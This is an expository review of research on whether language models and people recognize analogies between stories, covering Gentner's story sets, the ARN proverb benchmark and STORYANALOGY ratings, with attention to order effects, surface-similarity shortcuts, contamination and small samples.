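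Lewis and Mitchell then ran the far comparisons again on GPT-4 and on people they recruited online. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. The people were right 78% of the time in both orders, across 720 answers.

On the usual measure, GPT-4 scored 31 out of 36 (86%), higher than people's 78%. But on five stories it chose correctly only when the right answer came first. If a story counts only when the model gets it right in both orders, its score drops to 13 of 18 (72%). On this stricter measure, the earlier run scored between 9 and 11 of 18. There is no comparable human score because each person saw a story in only one order. People's average scores were equal for the two orders, but this doesn't quite prove that individuals are indifferent to order, because those who lean towards the first story could cancel out those who lean towards the second.

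GPT-4's choices depended on more than the order of the stories. A model that always chose the first story would get 18 right when the correct story came first and none when it came second. GPT-4 still got 13 right when the correct story came second. It seems to have preferred the same story in either order for most of the items and to have chosen by position for the rest.

### The sentence-by-sentence shortcut

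Lewis and Mitchell also noticed a flaw in the stories. In many of the 18 sets, the correct story resembles the query story sentence by sentence, and the distractor doesn't.

One query story is about Julius, a mule who finds some pears on a window sill. He thinks they look rotten and wants to get some to see whether he is right. They are too high, he is too weak with hunger to jump, and he is disappointed. In the far analogy, Cindy finds some records in a shop, thinks they look bad, wants to buy them to test her hunch, can't afford them and is disappointed. The six sentences of her story match the first six of Julius's, in the same order. In the distractor, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, gets over it and then decides that they were probably boring anyway. A model that compared the stories sentence by sentence, in order, would pick the correct Cindy story without working out why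 anything happened.

To remove this cue, Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct far analogy in all 18 sets and left the query stories and distractors unchanged. They shortened Cindy's story to three sentences, in which she sees the records, wants to buy them to find out whether they are as dull as she expects, and sadly can't afford them.

| | Original stories | Correct story paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
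| GPT-4 | 86% (31 of 36) | 72% (26 of 36) |
| People | 78% (564 of 720) | 70% (503 of 720) |

Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the parallel sentences may have helped both GPT-4 and people, and that GPT-4 may be more sensitive to them, but that 18 stories are too few to be sure. Without these sentences, people's score fell by 8 points, give or take 5, and GPT-4's by 14 points, give or take 18, with margins that treat the answers as independent. The clearest result is therefore that people also use the parallel sentences as a shortcut, or at least do worse without them.

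Alternatively, some of the paraphrases may be slightly worse analogies. Cindy's disappointment is an event in the original, as it is in Julius's story, but the paraphrase reduces it to the word "sadly". If the rewriting removed some of the shared structure along with the shared wording, a careful reader should be a little less certain of the answer.

### Embeddings, plain questions and hints

Inani and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, used only the far comparisons. They first used BERT, a 2018 Google language model, to turn each story into an embedding (a list of numbers), without asking it any question about analogy. They then measured the cosine similarity between the query story's embedding and each candidate's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

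The far analogy came out closer than the distractor in 14 of the 18 sets, or 78%. Random guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time. BERT scored higher than GPT-3 and matched the online participants, without any instruction to look for causes. This supports Lewis and Mitchell's suspicion that general textual resemblance is enough to get most of these items right. However, the margins were small, and BERT's preference was no stronger on the items that people found easy (correlation −0.03), so people probably chose differently.

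The researchers then tested four newer models, a larger and a smaller one from both OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and Meta (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters). With the plain prompt, each model read the three stories and answered in a single word. The researchers ran this 100 times per set, with the correct story first in half of the runs. With the enhanced prompt, a model first wrote hints about the three stories, and the researchers added those hints to the question.

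| Far comparisons | Plain question | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Students, from Webb and colleagues | 84.7% | |
| GPT-3, from Webb and colleagues | 66.7% | |
| GPT-4, from Webb and colleagues | 75.0% | |
| Online participants, from Lewis and Mitchell | 78.3% | |
| GPT-4, from Lewis and Mitchell | 86.1% | |
| BERT embeddings, from Inani and colleagues | 77.8% | |
| GPT-4o mini, from Inani and colleagues | 70.1% | 74.1% |
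| GPT-4o, from Inani and colleagues | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from Inani and colleagues | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from Inani and colleagues | 85.4% | 91.5% |

The larger model in each family did much better than the smaller one, and hints improved all four models' scores. Inani and colleagues say that the larger models match or exceed people. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the students could answer that both stories were equally analogous, which counted as wrong, while the models had to pick one. A model that can't tell the stories apart would still get about half right by guessing.

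The word "hints" also understates what the models wrote. In one query story, a principal raises his own pay but not his teachers', and Mrs. Jackson burns his office in revenge. In both candidate stories, a sailor named McGhee blows up his captain's cabin. In Story A, he does it after the captain takes a vacation and denies one to the crew. In Story B, he does it before that, out of impatience. The model's text went through both candidates and explained that only Story A was about revenge for an injustice, which amounts to a worked answer. The improvement therefore shows mainly that these models choose better when they reason in writing first.

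The template for the hint stage also puts the correct story first. If the researchers kept that order throughout, some of the gain could come from the order effect that Lewis and Mitchell found.

Inani and colleagues next asked whether models and people find the same stories hard. Across eight combinations of model and prompt, the model's accuracy on the 18 sets correlated significantly with the students' accuracy only once, for GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt (r = 0.53, p = 0.025). One significant result out of eight is weak evidence that models and people find the same stories hard. Llama 70B had the highest accuracy and the lowest correlations, perhaps partly because a model that gets nearly everything right leaves little variation to correlate.

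Four of the sets were much harder for the models than for the students. In one, Percy the mockingbird sings all summer and then asks a squirrel for seeds in return for a song. She refuses because he sings badly. In the far analogy, Sam spends his money on travel and gives his mother a present in the hope of a loan. She refuses because the present is junk. In the distractor, his mother refuses because he has wasted his time while she worked. Inani and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of the reason for the refusal.

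A more specific explanation may be that the stories resemble familiar fables. Percy's story is a twist on Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which the ant refuses to feed the grasshopper because it sang while the ant was working. The distractor restores the fable's original reason. Julius's story is a twist on the fox and the grapes, and in its distractor Cindy decides that the records were boring, much as the fox decides that the grapes are sour. A model or person who recognized the fable and matched its moral would choose the distractor. None of the three studies tested this.

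### How much 18 stories can tell

With 18 items, each answer changes the score by 5.6 percentage points. Someone guessing would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, so a score of 72% is barely distinguishable from chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with a result. It runs from about 67% to 97% for 16 correct answers out of 18, and from about 39% to 80% for 11. These ranges overlap, so GPT-4's order effect in Webb's data could be due to chance.

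Comparing the same story in both orders is a more sensitive check. In Lewis and Mitchell's run, GPT-4's answer changed from right to wrong on five stories, each time when the correct candidate moved to second place. If order made no difference, the probability that all five changes would favor the same position is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. The earlier run points in the same direction, but it used the same stories and model family, so it adds less evidence than a run on new stories would. An order effect is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

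GPT-4's score of 31 out of 36 has a confidence interval of roughly 71% to 94%, which includes the averages of both the online participants and the students. The interval should be even wider, because the 36 answers include each story twice. Inani and colleagues collected 1,800 answers from each model with each prompt, enough to measure precisely how a model does on these 18 stories, but not enough to tell much about how it would do on others of the same kind. Hints improved scores by 4 to 9 points, which is equivalent to fewer than two stories. The choice of participants also matters, since the averages of the online participants and the students differed by 6 points.

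A researcher needs about 250 different stories to measure an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points. For this reason, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) enlarged the story set in their replication, which shares the original's title, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and found the same story effects as Webb and colleagues, in the same direction and again statistically significant. This is good evidence that the original result was not a fluke of 18 stories or of one company's model.

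Models score lower on the harder task of ranking several stories from most to least analogous to a query story. Combs, Bihl and colleagues gave thirteen models this task, using two story sets that they call Rattermann and Wharton. GPT-4 scored highest on the Rattermann set, with 70%.

### Stories that the models may have read

Language models are trained on so much text that it may include the test itself, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on both the stories and the answers could choose correctly by recall, so its score would not show whether it can compare two unfamiliar stories.

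Gentner's stories have been in print since 1993, and a 2020 inventory of analogy problems made them available for download. Webb and colleagues wrote their digit and letter problems from scratch but reused these existing stories. They knew of no web page that carried the stories, and when they asked GPT-3 to complete partial ones, they found no sign that it had memorized them. This makes it less likely that GPT-3 had memorized long passages verbatim, but a model can learn something from a text that it can't recite.

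Lewis and Mitchell thought that published tests of this kind had probably appeared in the models' training data. They paraphrased the correct story but kept the distractor word for word, which only partly addresses the problem, because a model that remembered the distractor as the wrong answer could still avoid it. The order effect they found is some evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized the answers, since a model that had should not have missed five stories when the correct one came second.

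Inani and colleagues raise the same worry about their larger models, which could have memorized more of their training data. They argue that the gains from hints show reasoning beyond rote memory. That is a reasonable interpretation of the gains, but it doesn't explain how the models reached 82% or 85% without hints.

The risk grows as studies publish the stories they use. Webb and colleagues' paper prints Karla's set with the correct and incorrect stories labeled, and Lewis and Mitchell posted all 18 originals and their paraphrases online. The training data of any model trained since then could include them.

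GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, appear to be the newest models with published scores on these 18 stories. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left for future work the models trained to reason at length before answering. The order and paraphrase effects were found in a 2023 version of GPT-4. A model from 2026 might well get all 18 right in both orders, but the answers have been public for so long that new stories would be a much better test.

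### Emergent reasoning or brittle matching

Webb and colleagues called the ability they found emergent, meaning that it appeared without training for the task. Lewis and Mitchell called the models brittle because their scores fall after small changes that leave the analogy intact. The two groups' views are closer on the stories themselves. Webb and colleagues listed causal comparisons between distant stories among GPT-3's weaknesses, and Lewis and Mitchell allow that the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning. They disagree about what to conclude when a model fails on an altered problem.

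Most of that argument has been about puzzles made of letters. Critics scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did much worse while people's performance hardly changed. The critics called these problems counterfactual tasks because they are meant to differ from anything in the training text. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that continuing a sequence in a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position, and that language models count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to find the positions and did about as well as people. Without code it got only 22% right. Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver needs only to see which letter comes next in the list, and that GPT-4 could do this almost perfectly when they asked it directly.

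Trouble with counting can't explain the results on stories, because choosing between two stories requires no counting. But the principle behind the reply, that one should separate the ability under test from the other skills a task demands, also applies to answer order. Favoring the first option is a fault in answering, and a model could have it while still comparing the stories correctly in most cases. A drop in accuracy under paraphrase is harder to excuse this way, since recognizing the same plot in different words is close to what analogy means.

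Lewis and Mitchell hold that neither order nor paraphrase should affect a robust reasoner. Paraphrase affected people, though order did not, so people are not robust by that standard either. A clearly larger drop for models than for people would support the charge that models are brittle, but the 18 stories are too few to establish one. Webb and colleagues' forecast has held up better so far, since larger models did become more accurate on the far comparisons, and by 2024 the best scored about as well as the students.

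Models can match people's scores without thinking as people do, and the weak item-by-item correlations suggest that they find different stories difficult from those people do. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell now regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Webb, with Yang, Campbell and colleagues, has looked for the mechanisms directly in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

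In their reply, Webb and colleagues had also appealed to research on children and animals, but for the opposite reason. They warned that a subject may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. The story set is open to both errors. A model may compare the stories correctly but answer wrongly because it prefers the first candidate, or it may answer correctly by relying on parallel sentences instead of comparing the stories, as BERT's 14 right answers out of 18 suggest.

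## Choosing the analogous story over a look-alike: the ARN benchmark

Analogical Reasoning on Narratives (ARN), which Sourati and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, is much larger than Gentner's 18 story sets. Of its 1,096 questions, 254 pair a far analogy with a near distractor, the combination that the studies of Gentner's stories left out. To produce so many questions, the researchers used proverbs and software for work that Gentner and her co-authors had done by hand, so the meaning of ARN's scores depends on how well the proverbs and software replaced that work.

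### Stories written to fit a proverb

ARN's stories come from *ePiC*, which Ghosh and Srivastava (2021) created to test whether models could match a story to the proverb it illustrates. They collected English proverbs from two websites, removed variants of the same saying and kept 250. They then paid online workers 50 cents a story, with ten different workers writing for each proverb. In total, 166 people wrote 2,500 stories, averaging about four sentences each.

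For the proverb "Prevention is better than cure", one worker wrote a story about a student who puts off his English assignments until the last week and finishes them in misery. Another wrote about an epidemic in which doctors tell people to wash their hands, and those who refuse die while waiting for a vaccine.

Ghosh and Srivastava asked the workers to avoid the proverb's own words, and the workers mostly did. A story shares 1.27 words on average with its proverb, counting words like "the", compared with 1.06 for a random proverb. The word overlap between two stories (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair) is also only slightly higher when they were written for the same proverb (0.107) than for different proverbs (0.098).

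This makes it hard to find a story's partners by resemblance. Ghosh and Srivastava tried it with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into an embedding. For each of 1,000 stories, they checked whether the story with the closest embedding illustrated the same proverb. It did 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess, since each story shared its proverb with three of the other 999.

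### From stories to questions

Sourati and colleagues treat two stories as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. They first rewrote stories that did not fit their proverbs and merged proverbs with the same meaning, leaving 223 proverbs with 10 to 40 stories each. Without the merging, a story for "never judge a book by its cover" could have been a distractor for a story about deceptive appearances. They then built the questions in five steps.

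1. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, list each story's characters, the relationships between them, and their actions, goals and locations. A graduate student checked the lists for 100 stories and found that more than 94% of the items were really in the text.
2. They compared stories on each of these five elements. A version of Sentence-BERT turned the two lists for an element into embeddings, and the researchers took the cosine similarity of the two. If it reached a threshold that they had set by hand, the stories overlapped on that element.
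3. They paired query stories with overlapping stories that had a different proverb, which became the distractors. A distractor that overlaps with its query story on three or more elements is near, and one with fewer overlaps is far. This gave 548 pairs, 254 with a near distractor and 294 with a far one.
4. As the far analogy for each query story, they took the story with the same proverb that Sentence-BERT rated least similar to it.
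5. They had GPT-3.5 draft the near analogies, because ePiC has almost none. The prompt gave the proverb and synonyms for some of the query story's elements. GPT-3.5 did not reliably produce a story that fit the proverb, so the researchers edited the drafts by hand.

Each of the 548 pairs appears once with the near analogy and once with the far one, which makes 1,096 triples, each with a query story, an analogy and a distractor. Two of the researchers read all of them and revised or removed fewer than 30. The triples fall into four partitions, one for each combination of near or far analogy with near or far distractor.

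Here is a triple from the hardest partition, in shortened form.

- Query story: Johnny has too many projects and too many short deadlines, and he is stressed. He keeps working as hard as he can. His boss notices and offers him a raise and his choice of future projects.
- Far analogy: A woman spends days in bed crying after a breakup. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets a man. Tomorrow is their second anniversary.
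- Near distractor: A man has worked hard for ten years without a raise. He asks his boss for one, the boss refuses, and he decides to do as little as he can from then on.

Both office stories have a worker, a boss, a workplace and a possible raise. The woman's story has none of these, but it also moves from a bad time to a good one.

### What the first models scored

Sourati and colleagues tested eleven language models zero-shot, meaning without solved examples in the prompt. They told each model that stories can correspond in the high-level message they convey, and asked which of the two candidates corresponded better to the query story. As a baseline, they chose the candidate whose Sentence-BERT embedding was closer to the query story's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

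| | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 294 | 254 | 294 | 254 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 81.3 | 50.4 | 21.7 |
| UnifiedQA-11B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 74.6 |
| Embedding baseline | 84.3 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| People | 98.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 |

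When the analogy was near, GPT-4 did almost as well as people. When it was far, GPT-4 did little better than chance with a far distractor and much worse than chance with a near one. Replacing the far distractor with a near one lowered GPT-4's score by 28 points and people's by about 5.

The human scores come from two research assistants who had written instructions and answered 120 of the questions, 30 from each partition. They agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.865, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their 91.4% on the hardest partition rests on only 30 questions, so their true accuracy there could be from about 76% to 97%. People who had not studied the instructions might do worse. But even 76% is far above GPT-4's 29.1%, so the small sample does not explain the gap between people and the models of 2023.

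UnifiedQA-11B, a much smaller model from 2020 trained on question answering, was an exception. It did better on the hardest partition than on the easiest. Sourati and colleagues suggest that its training suited a question with two options. However, its two smaller versions scored only 50.5% and 44.4% on the hardest partition, and the 11B model's score fell from 74.6% to 52.9% when the researchers reworded the question. Because the result depends so much on model size and wording, it is weak evidence that the model reasons about structure.

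### What a score below chance means

GPT-4 scored 29.1% on the 254 questions in the hardest partition. The standard deviation for random guessing on that many questions is 3.1 points, so GPT-4 scored almost seven standard deviations below chance. It picked the wrong story about 180 times, and reversing all its answers would have given a score of 70.9%. To be wrong so consistently, it must have detected some difference between the candidates.

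In this partition, only the wrong story shares at least three elements with the query story, so the most natural explanation is that surface similarity drew GPT-4 to the wrong story. The same tendency would have helped it in the easiest partition, where it scored 94.0%.

The results of changing the prompt support this. When Sourati and colleagues dropped the explanation about high-level messages and asked only for the most similar story, GPT-4's score on the hardest partition fell from 29.1% to 17.7%, while its score on the easiest hardly changed. The explanation had therefore helped GPT-4 choose the analogous story, but its score on the hardest partition was low even with that help. GPT-3.5 scored slightly better on the hardest partition without the explanation. Gentner's students, by contrast, gave plot more weight even when they were rating overall similarity.

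The researchers also tested which overlaps misled the models most by leaving out the distractors that depended on each element in turn. Shared actions misled GPT-4 the most. In Gentner's terms an action is often a relation, so GPT-4 was matching more than characters and places, but it gave too much weight to isolated events and too little to what connected them.

A model that scores below chance may still have detected the analogy but been influenced more by surface similarity. GPT-4's explanations give some support for this. In one query story, a bee pollinates a flower in the middle of the night instead of the early morning, and the flower wilts. The correct candidate is about a pastor who preaches for two hours at a football tournament, where nobody wants to listen. GPT-4 explained that going against the expected order of things can have bad consequences, which fits the pastor story well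 enough, but it chose a story about a man who tries to win a princess with flattery.

Other errors had little to do with surface similarity. In one query story, Max, a ferocious-looking dog, barks at a deaf man but lets him walk by unharmed. In the correct match, the loser of a class election threatens to ruin the winner's presidency, but he made the same threat last year and didn't follow through. GPT-4 instead chose a story about a woman who ignores a friend's messages without knowing that the friend's boyfriend has just left her. Its explanation was that both stories involve a misunderstanding due to a lack of information. That general message fits the woman's story but misses the point of the dog's, which is that a threat can be empty.

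The answer format may have made GPT-4's results worse. The prompt required it to name its choice before giving a reason, so it chose a story before writing anything about what the stories meant.

### Solved examples and step-by-step prompts

To test whether examples would help, Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 two, four or six solved questions before each new one. The researchers picked the solved questions at random and averaged the scores over three runs.

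The examples raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 by close to 10 points on far analogies but cost them much of their accuracy on near ones. Giving them more examples recovered part of that loss. GPT-4 changed little on either kind. Whether the examples contained near or far analogies made little difference. Examples with near analogies also improved GPT-3.5's score on far ones, and six examples with far analogies lowered its score on near ones slightly less than two did.

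The models may not have learned to recognize structure. Their scores rose on far analogies and fell on near ones, as expected if they had only learned to rely less on resemblance. If they had compared the stories' structures more accurately, their scores on near analogies should have held steady or improved.

Step-by-step examples, in which the model wrote down the proverb-like message of each of the three stories before choosing, worked better than ordinary solved questions. With them, the two GPT models gained up to 30 points on far analogies compared with no examples. They still lost accuracy on near analogies, but less than with ordinary solved questions, so the improvement was more than a shift in preference. GPT-4 had scored 44% on the two far partitions together without examples, so a 30-point gain would have taken it to 74% at most, about 20 points below the research assistants.

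These gains suggest that the models could often work out what a story meant when the prompt made them, but did not do so by default. However, the step-by-step prompt also revealed the benchmark's criterion. ARN counts two stories as analogous if they share a proverb, and the prompt told the model to find the proverb, much as Gick and Holyoak told their students that an earlier story might contain a hint. Success with this prompt therefore shows that a model can abstract once it is told which kind of abstraction to look for.

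### Shortcuts in the questions

The embedding baseline scored only 1.0% on the hardest partition, or two or three right answers out of 254, partly because of how the researchers built the questions. The baseline picks the story that Sentence-BERT rates as closer to the query story. The researchers used the same version of Sentence-BERT to choose the far analogies, as the least similar stories with the right proverb, and to find distractors that overlapped with the query story. This meant the baseline was almost bound to fail.

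Choosing purely by surface similarity should give the right answer about half the time when both candidates are near or both are far. The Sentence-BERT baseline scored 71.5% when both were near but only 12.6% when both were far, so it usually rated the far distractor as closer to the query story than the far analogy. The far distractors were chosen because they overlapped with the query story in some way, whereas the far analogies were chosen to be as unlike it as possible. Surface similarity therefore works against the right answer in both partitions with far analogies, which makes GPT-4's 57.1% slightly better than it looks.

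Always picking the story that Sentence-BERT rates as less similar would score 99.0% on the hardest partition, higher than the research assistants. This rule requires no understanding of the stories. It would score 87.4% with two far candidates, 28.5% with two near ones and 15.7% on the easiest partition. Its average, about 58%, is close to the 57.3% average for all the systems in the original study.

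Sourati and colleagues recognized that a model could succeed on the hardest partition by choosing the dissimilar story, but argued that models answering each question in isolation had little chance to develop such a rule. This argument is fair for the zero-shot scores, but weaker for a model that has seen solved questions and weaker still for one trained on ARN. Reporting all four partitions guards against the problem, since a rule that succeeds on one by ignoring structure should fail on another.

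Even that protection may be incomplete, because the near analogies could be recognizable by their style. GPT-3.5 drafted them, while online workers wrote nearly everything else. One near analogy begins "Once upon a time, two lifelong buddies stumbled upon a mysterious box", while its query story includes the words "Jucy should be content of what Maria gives to her". When McGovern and colleagues put ARN's 1,315 distinct stories through a grammar filter, about a third failed. A model could do well in all four partitions by picking the polished story when there is one and the less similar story when there isn't. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do this, and the researchers' hand editing may have reduced the contrast in style. But a model biased toward fluent, machine-like prose would score higher on near analogies, so high scores there are weaker evidence of analogical reasoning than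 they appear.

### Is a shared proverb a shared structure?

Sourati and colleagues argue that a proverb abstractly summarizes a story's causal structure, so two stories with the same proverb share that structure. Johnny's story and its correct answer show that stories can share a proverb without sharing a causal structure. Johnny works hard, his boss notices, and the work earns him a raise. The woman in the correct answer stays in bed until a friend drags her to a party, where she is lucky. In structure-mapping notation, Johnny's story contains CAUSE[WORKS-ON(Johnny, projects), GAINS(Johnny, raise)], and hers has no effort to put in the first slot. The two stories do share a change from misery to happiness, but so do the story of the clerk who earns a promotion and the story of the clerk who works late for months and then wins the lottery, which was given earlier as an example of a good distractor.

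Khojasteh and colleagues found three patterns in how ARN's correct answers relate to their query stories. In some pairs the events correspond in order, as structure-mapping theory requires. They put Johnny and the woman in this group, which shows that people can disagree even about the clearest type. In other pairs only the outcome matches, and the events leading up to it hardly matter. In a third group, the two stories teach the same lesson through opposite examples. In one such pair, a pastor busy preaching to others neglects his own children, who grow up without faith, while a devout father in the analogous story takes his children to worship and passes his faith on.

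Both stories are about looking after one's own family first, but in one the parent neglects the children and loses something, and in the other he attends to them and gains it. Gentner's theory would reject this match, as it rejects the one between the promoted and dismissed clerks. Khojasteh and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurs, so it is hard to say how much of ARN tests the ability Gentner described. They did find that the ambiguity confuses models. One model rejected a candidate when it read the full text, because the ending was the opposite of the query story's, but accepted the same candidate as having the same structure when it read a list of events.

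The reverse problem is that stories with different proverbs can be analogous. McGovern and colleagues give an example of the hardest kind of triple, in which Mark, a new chief executive, rushes into a bid for a startup, and months later the company finds that the bid is costing it a fortune. The proverb is "Hindsight is always twenty-twenty", and the correct answer is a story about someone who looks back on several years of burned turkeys. In the distractor, another new chief executive decides to change a laptop's microchip, then realizes that the old hardware won't work with it. He has also made a decision that turns out to be wrong, so a reader could reasonably choose this story.

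Ghosh and Srivastava's data give a rough idea of how often proverbs overlap in this way. Online workers matched each of 100 stories to one of five proverbs, with wrong options that a trained model tended to confuse with the right one. The workers were right 78.7% of the time. In 15 of their 64 errors, the proverb they chose suited the story just as well as the official answer. In 7 of those 15, the two proverbs meant nearly the same thing, such as "there's no accounting for tastes" and "beauty is in the eye of the beholder". So about one answer in twenty was marked wrong but defensible, on questions designed to be confusing.

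*BRoverbs* (2025), a similar test in Portuguese, had the same problem, because random distractors sometimes gave a question a second right answer. The paper describes checking the distractors by hand, then re-examining every question that at least one of four commercial models had missed, about 12% of the total.

ARN's merged proverbs and hand checks probably removed most such cases, and the research assistants' high scores suggest that few remain. But the assistants knew they were looking for a common message, so their agreement shows that ARN's answers are consistent by that standard. It does not show whether two stories with the same message also have the same causes and effects. ARN is best understood as a test of matching stories by their moral. This requires abstraction, because the reader has to ignore nearly all the details, but it does not always require mapping one set of events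 onto another.

### Scores since 2024

All the scores in the table come from models from 2024 or earlier. Within each model family that Sourati and colleagues tested, the largest version scored about 10 points higher on average than the smallest. McGovern and colleagues switched to ranking in 2026 because they found the two-story choice trivially easy. They don't report scores for that choice or name the models that solved it, so the table has no newer results for the strongest systems.

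Newer scores for small models are much less impressive. Khojasteh and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba released in 2025, as a baseline for their own system. With a plain question about the stories' messages, it scored 88% on near analogies and 47% on far ones. GPT-4 had scored 93% and 44% on the same groups of questions in the original study. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50% on far analogies. Small open models in 2026 thus performed roughly as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, and were similarly weak on far analogies.

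When Khojasteh and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to match stories event by event instead of by their messages, its score on near analogies fell from 88% to 52%, and its score on far analogies rose only from 47% to 52%. They conclude that inferring a story's message is a different skill from aligning its events, and that models may reach the message by learned shortcuts. The drop could also mean that a small model struggles with a more complicated instruction, since carefully matching events should make most near analogies easy to find.

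A current model's perfect score on ARN would be hard to interpret because the answers may have been in its training data, as with Gentner's stories. Ghosh and Srivastava published the 2,500 stories with their proverbs in 2021, and Sourati and colleagues have put the complete set of questions online as a spreadsheet. Workers could write new stories the same way for about 50 cents each. But the proverbs would still be familiar, so a model could answer many questions by recognizing a saying it has seen thousands of times in training, rather than by finding a pattern that nobody has named.

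## Benchmarks based on people's ratings of story similarity

ARN treats two stories as analogous when their writers set out to illustrate the same proverb. A more direct way to make an answer key is to ask people how similar two stories are. Researchers have done this on a large scale with pairs of two-sentence stories and with Wikipedia plot summaries. In both cases they had to decide which kind of similarity to ask about and what to do when raters disagreed.

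### Separate ratings for entities and relations

*STORYANALOGY* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings for 24,388 pairs of stories of about 20 words each. Analogies are too rare in ordinary text to find this many by searching, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write them. They showed it a few of the 28 analogies their team had put together, then gave it a short text about a scientific process or an everyday event and asked for an analogous one. For other pairs, they gave it only a word analogy, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and it wrote both stories.

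Crowd workers then rated the pairs on two scales from 0 to 3, with five workers for each rating. Entity similarity (EntSim) is how alike the things and topics in the two stories are. Relation similarity (RelSim) is how well the relations line up, including the links between events and any moral or purpose. These correspond roughly to surface and structural similarity. Cheng and colleagues combined the average ratings into an analogy score:

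α = RelSim / (1 + EntSim)

The score α is relation similarity (RelSim) divided by entity similarity (EntSim), with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. In one pair of stories, Tom receives the key to an entrance and discovers it is the wrong key, and Jane receives the password to a website and discovers it is the wrong password. The workers gave this pair an EntSim of 1.0 and a RelSim of 2.7, so α = 2.7 / (1 + 1.0) = 1.35.

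| Pair | EntSim | RelSim | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing seeds into fertilized soil; massaging lotion into skin | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.60 |
| The wrong key; the wrong password | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| A student learns by reading a book; a cat hones its hunting by chasing a mouse | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| A tray of cool water goes into the freezer; a bucket of warm water goes into the refrigerator | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
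| A river floods; a woman gets a haircut | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

α is high only for far analogies. The tray and bucket pair matches perfectly in its relations, yet it scores slightly below the student and cat pair, whose relations match poorly. A pair with nothing in common except a few loosely matching relations (EntSim 0, RelSim 1) would score 1.0, higher than either. In Gentner's theory, the tray and bucket pair is a literal similarity, with as much shared structure as a good analogy. So α is useful for finding far analogies but a poor measure of how much structure two stories share.

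The workers agreed moderately well with one another. When Cheng and colleagues reduced each scale to two categories, Fleiss's kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's, was 0.47 for entities and 0.42 for relations. The workers' ratings also correlated with experts' ratings, at 0.65 for entities and 0.70 for relations.

Models from 2023 and earlier could predict the separate ratings to some extent, but not α. The similarity between two stories' embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 had a correlation of 0.37 with EntSim, 0.27 with RelSim and 0.01 with α. This is expected, because α rises with one rating and falls with the other, while embedding similarity tends to rise with both. ChatGPT, which rated each scale separately, did little better on α (0.02). A small model trained on the rated pairs reached a correlation of 0.25 with α. The correlation between the crowd workers' α and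 the experts' was 0.63.

### Picking the analogous story out of four

The researchers also made 360 multiple-choice questions from pairs with an EntSim below 1.0 and a RelSim above 2.0, so the right answer is always a far analogy. Two of the three distractors are random stories. The third is a near distractor, whose nouns resemble those of the story in the question but fewer than half of whose words are the same.

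In one question, acid in rainwater breaks down rock, and plants grow in it. In the correct answer, salty ocean water erodes metal, and corals thrive on it. In the near distractor, plant roots break up rock and plant acids dissolve it. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose each type of answer, averaged over several prompts.

| | Correct story | Near distractor | Either random story |
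|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 45.4 | 37.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.1 | 55.8 | 7.1 |
| ChatGPT | 32.4 | 59.5 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 28.6 | 59.7 | 11.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

People chose the correct story 85.7% of the time. The models rarely picked the random stories, so they were not guessing. But when ChatGPT chose between the correct story and the near distractor, it picked the correct one only 35% of the time. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake on ARN's hardest questions. Different researchers found this mistake using different stories, so the models of 2023 probably gave too much weight to surface similarity.

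However, some of the near distractors may be better answers than the answer key implies. The researchers chose them for their nouns and did not collect ratings of how well their relations matched those in the query story. In the example, plant acids dissolve rock much as the acid in rainwater does, so a reader could defend that answer as a near analogy. One version of the question explained that a creative analogy should have few similar entities and similar relations. This raised GPT-3.5's score from 34% to 44%, still far below the human score, so some of the errors arose because the question hadn't explained which kind of match the researchers wanted.

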